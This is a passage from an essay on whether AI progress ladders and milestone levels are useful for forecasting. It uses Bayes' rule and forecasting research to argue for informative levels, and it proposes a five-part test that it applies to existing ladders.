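- Did OpenAI announce by the end of September that it had reached the goal? Yes, without any doubt.
- Could its AI do some well-defined tasks of a few days with human direction? Very probably. METR's 27-hour time horizon is more than three working days, and Redwood Research had seen models do much longer projects when the results were easy to check.
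- Was it as good at AI research as a human intern? Outsiders can't tell, because OpenAI never specified the tasks, the success rate or the interns.

A forecaster who had said 70 percent in October 2025 would get a Brier score of 0.09 on the first question, but the third question cannot be scored.

The 2028 goal has the same problem. The Decoder described a fully autonomous researcher that runs its own projects, while OpenAI's September post describes one that "can work under human supervision". These could easily be different systems, so anyone forecasting the date should specify now which one they mean.

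### Which levels could change someone's mind

A forecaster can earn an excellent score on levels that teach nobody anything. Imagine two views of AI research. On the fast view, automation speeds up research, which brings more automation. On the slow view, progress stalls at the tasks AI can't do. Reaching a level is evidence between them only if they gave it different odds, as Bayes' rule makes explicit:

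$$\frac{P(\text{fast}\mid E)}{P(\text{slow}\mid E)}=\frac{P(\text{fast})}{P(\text{slow})}\times\frac{P(E\mid\text{fast})}{P(E\mid\text{slow})}$$

*E* is the event that AI reaches the level by some deadline. The table uses invented odds for someone who starts by giving each view a 50 percent chance.

| Level | Odds on the fast view | Odds on the slow view | Belief in the fast view if AI reaches it | Belief if it doesn't |
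|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes most of a company's code | 95% | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| AI doubles the pace of research | 60% | 15% | 80% | 32% |
| AI runs the whole laboratory | 10% | 1% | 91% | 48% |

The code level provides no useful evidence. Reaching the laboratory level would be the most persuasive evidence, but there is only a 5.5 percent chance that AI will reach it. If we average the squared change in belief over both outcomes, reaching a level or not, the doubling level is more than five times as informative as the laboratory level. A ladder meant to settle disagreements needs levels like the doubling one, where the views give different forecasts and neither outcome is almost certain.

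Real disagreements may be hard to put in this form. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. Participants agreed that extreme scenarios were possible but disagreed about how likely they were. Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the matter, because each side can explain away the other's evidence. If AI struggles to operate a mouse and keyboard, skeptics see a sign of limited intelligence, while people who expect fast progress blame poor software tools that they think will soon be fixed. If AI automates more research tasks, those who expect fast progress see acceleration, while skeptics say that these were the easy tasks and the next ones will be different.

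If both sides give their odds before an event, they can't change them by explaining the result afterwards, but this won't work if they expect the same thing for years. That could happen on the ladder of research tasks that Toner and colleagues set out, which runs from engineering through conducting experiments and coming up with ideas to strategy and leadership. They warn that there may be little data on the upper levels until shortly before full automation. As a partial workaround, they suggest timing how long AI takes to get from each level to the next, though this means extrapolating from two or three intervals of unknown size.

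*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* describes a slow scenario and a fast one, then looks for signs that would appear in only one of them. AI keeps improving at mathematics and coding in both scenarios, so that progress alone does little to distinguish them. Better signs are AI succeeding at messy tasks without clear right answers, and at least one breakthrough a year as important as the first reasoning models.

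Even in the slow scenario, which runs to 2035, AI makes human researchers about twice as fast. METR's estimate this November that Anthropic's models were improving at double the old pace therefore doesn't refute that scenario by itself. The date does count against it, because a doubling in 2026 is much more likely on the fast view than on the slow one. Reaching a level can lose most of its value as evidence if the forecast gave no deadline.

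In *Conditional Trees* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute developed a procedure for finding informative questions. Its researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters about which events would most change their minds on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The interviews produced 75 questions, which the researchers arranged into trees, with each answer leading to further questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated the risk of extinction given each answer. On average, the questions that would resolve by 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting sites.

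That result is promising for anyone choosing a ladder's levels, but "informative" here means that eight people said they would change their minds, not that they would or should. Conditional forecasts are also hard to score, because AI either reaches a level or doesn't, and nobody can check the forecast for the case that didn't happen. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts first among the open problems for AI forecasters, which now match top humans on ordinary questions.

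### A test for a ladder

Someone who wants to know whether a ladder predicts better than a trend line could run the following test.

1. **Fix the levels.** Publish each level's tasks, human comparison, success rate, cost limit and judge, along with the placement rule. Later changes apply only to later forecasts.
2. **Use independent raters.** At least two people who don't work for the developer place each system without seeing each other's ratings, and publish how often they agreed beyond chance.
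3. **Check the order across developers.** Keep the levels in their published order and look for pairs of systems that reached two of them in opposite orders.
4. **Record a baseline forecast.** On the same day, and with the same data, someone who hasn't seen the ladder's forecasts gives probabilities for the same questions by extending trends.
5. **Score the outcomes.** Grade both sets of probabilities with a proper scoring rule chosen beforehand, and report the difference with an error range that allows for correlated answers.

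Alexander notes that hiring superforecasters to produce the baseline costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, but that an AI forecaster can now do the work. The AI should get the questions without the names of the levels, since it may have read the ladder in training. The test should concentrate on questions where the ladder's forecast and the baseline differ widely, because those need the smallest sample.

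No AI ladder has come close to passing all five parts:

| Ladder | Levels fixed | Independent raters | Order across developers | Baseline forecast | Proper scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's five levels | loosely | no | disputed | no | no |
| Google DeepMind's grid | partly, no task list | no | guaranteed by definition | no dates to compare | no |
| Automation levels AL0 to AL5 | mostly | no, Claude models rate the tasks | one company only | no | no |
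| AI Futures Project's levels | yes | no | too early to tell | no | not yet due |
| Self-driving levels | yes | partly, regulators approve some systems | failed as a market forecast | no | no |

The AI Futures Project is the best placed to finish the test, because it publishes probabilities for well-defined levels and keeps its old forecasts. It lacks an outside judge to decide when a company has reached the Automated Coder level, and a rival set of probabilities to beat. The 2016 survey did get a proper score, but its list of milestones was not a ladder.

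NASA's readiness levels have come closest to beating a baseline, because they helped to explain how much earlier programs overran their managers' schedules. A harder test is to publish delays predicted from the levels for new programs and see whether they give more accurate dates than the managers' own.
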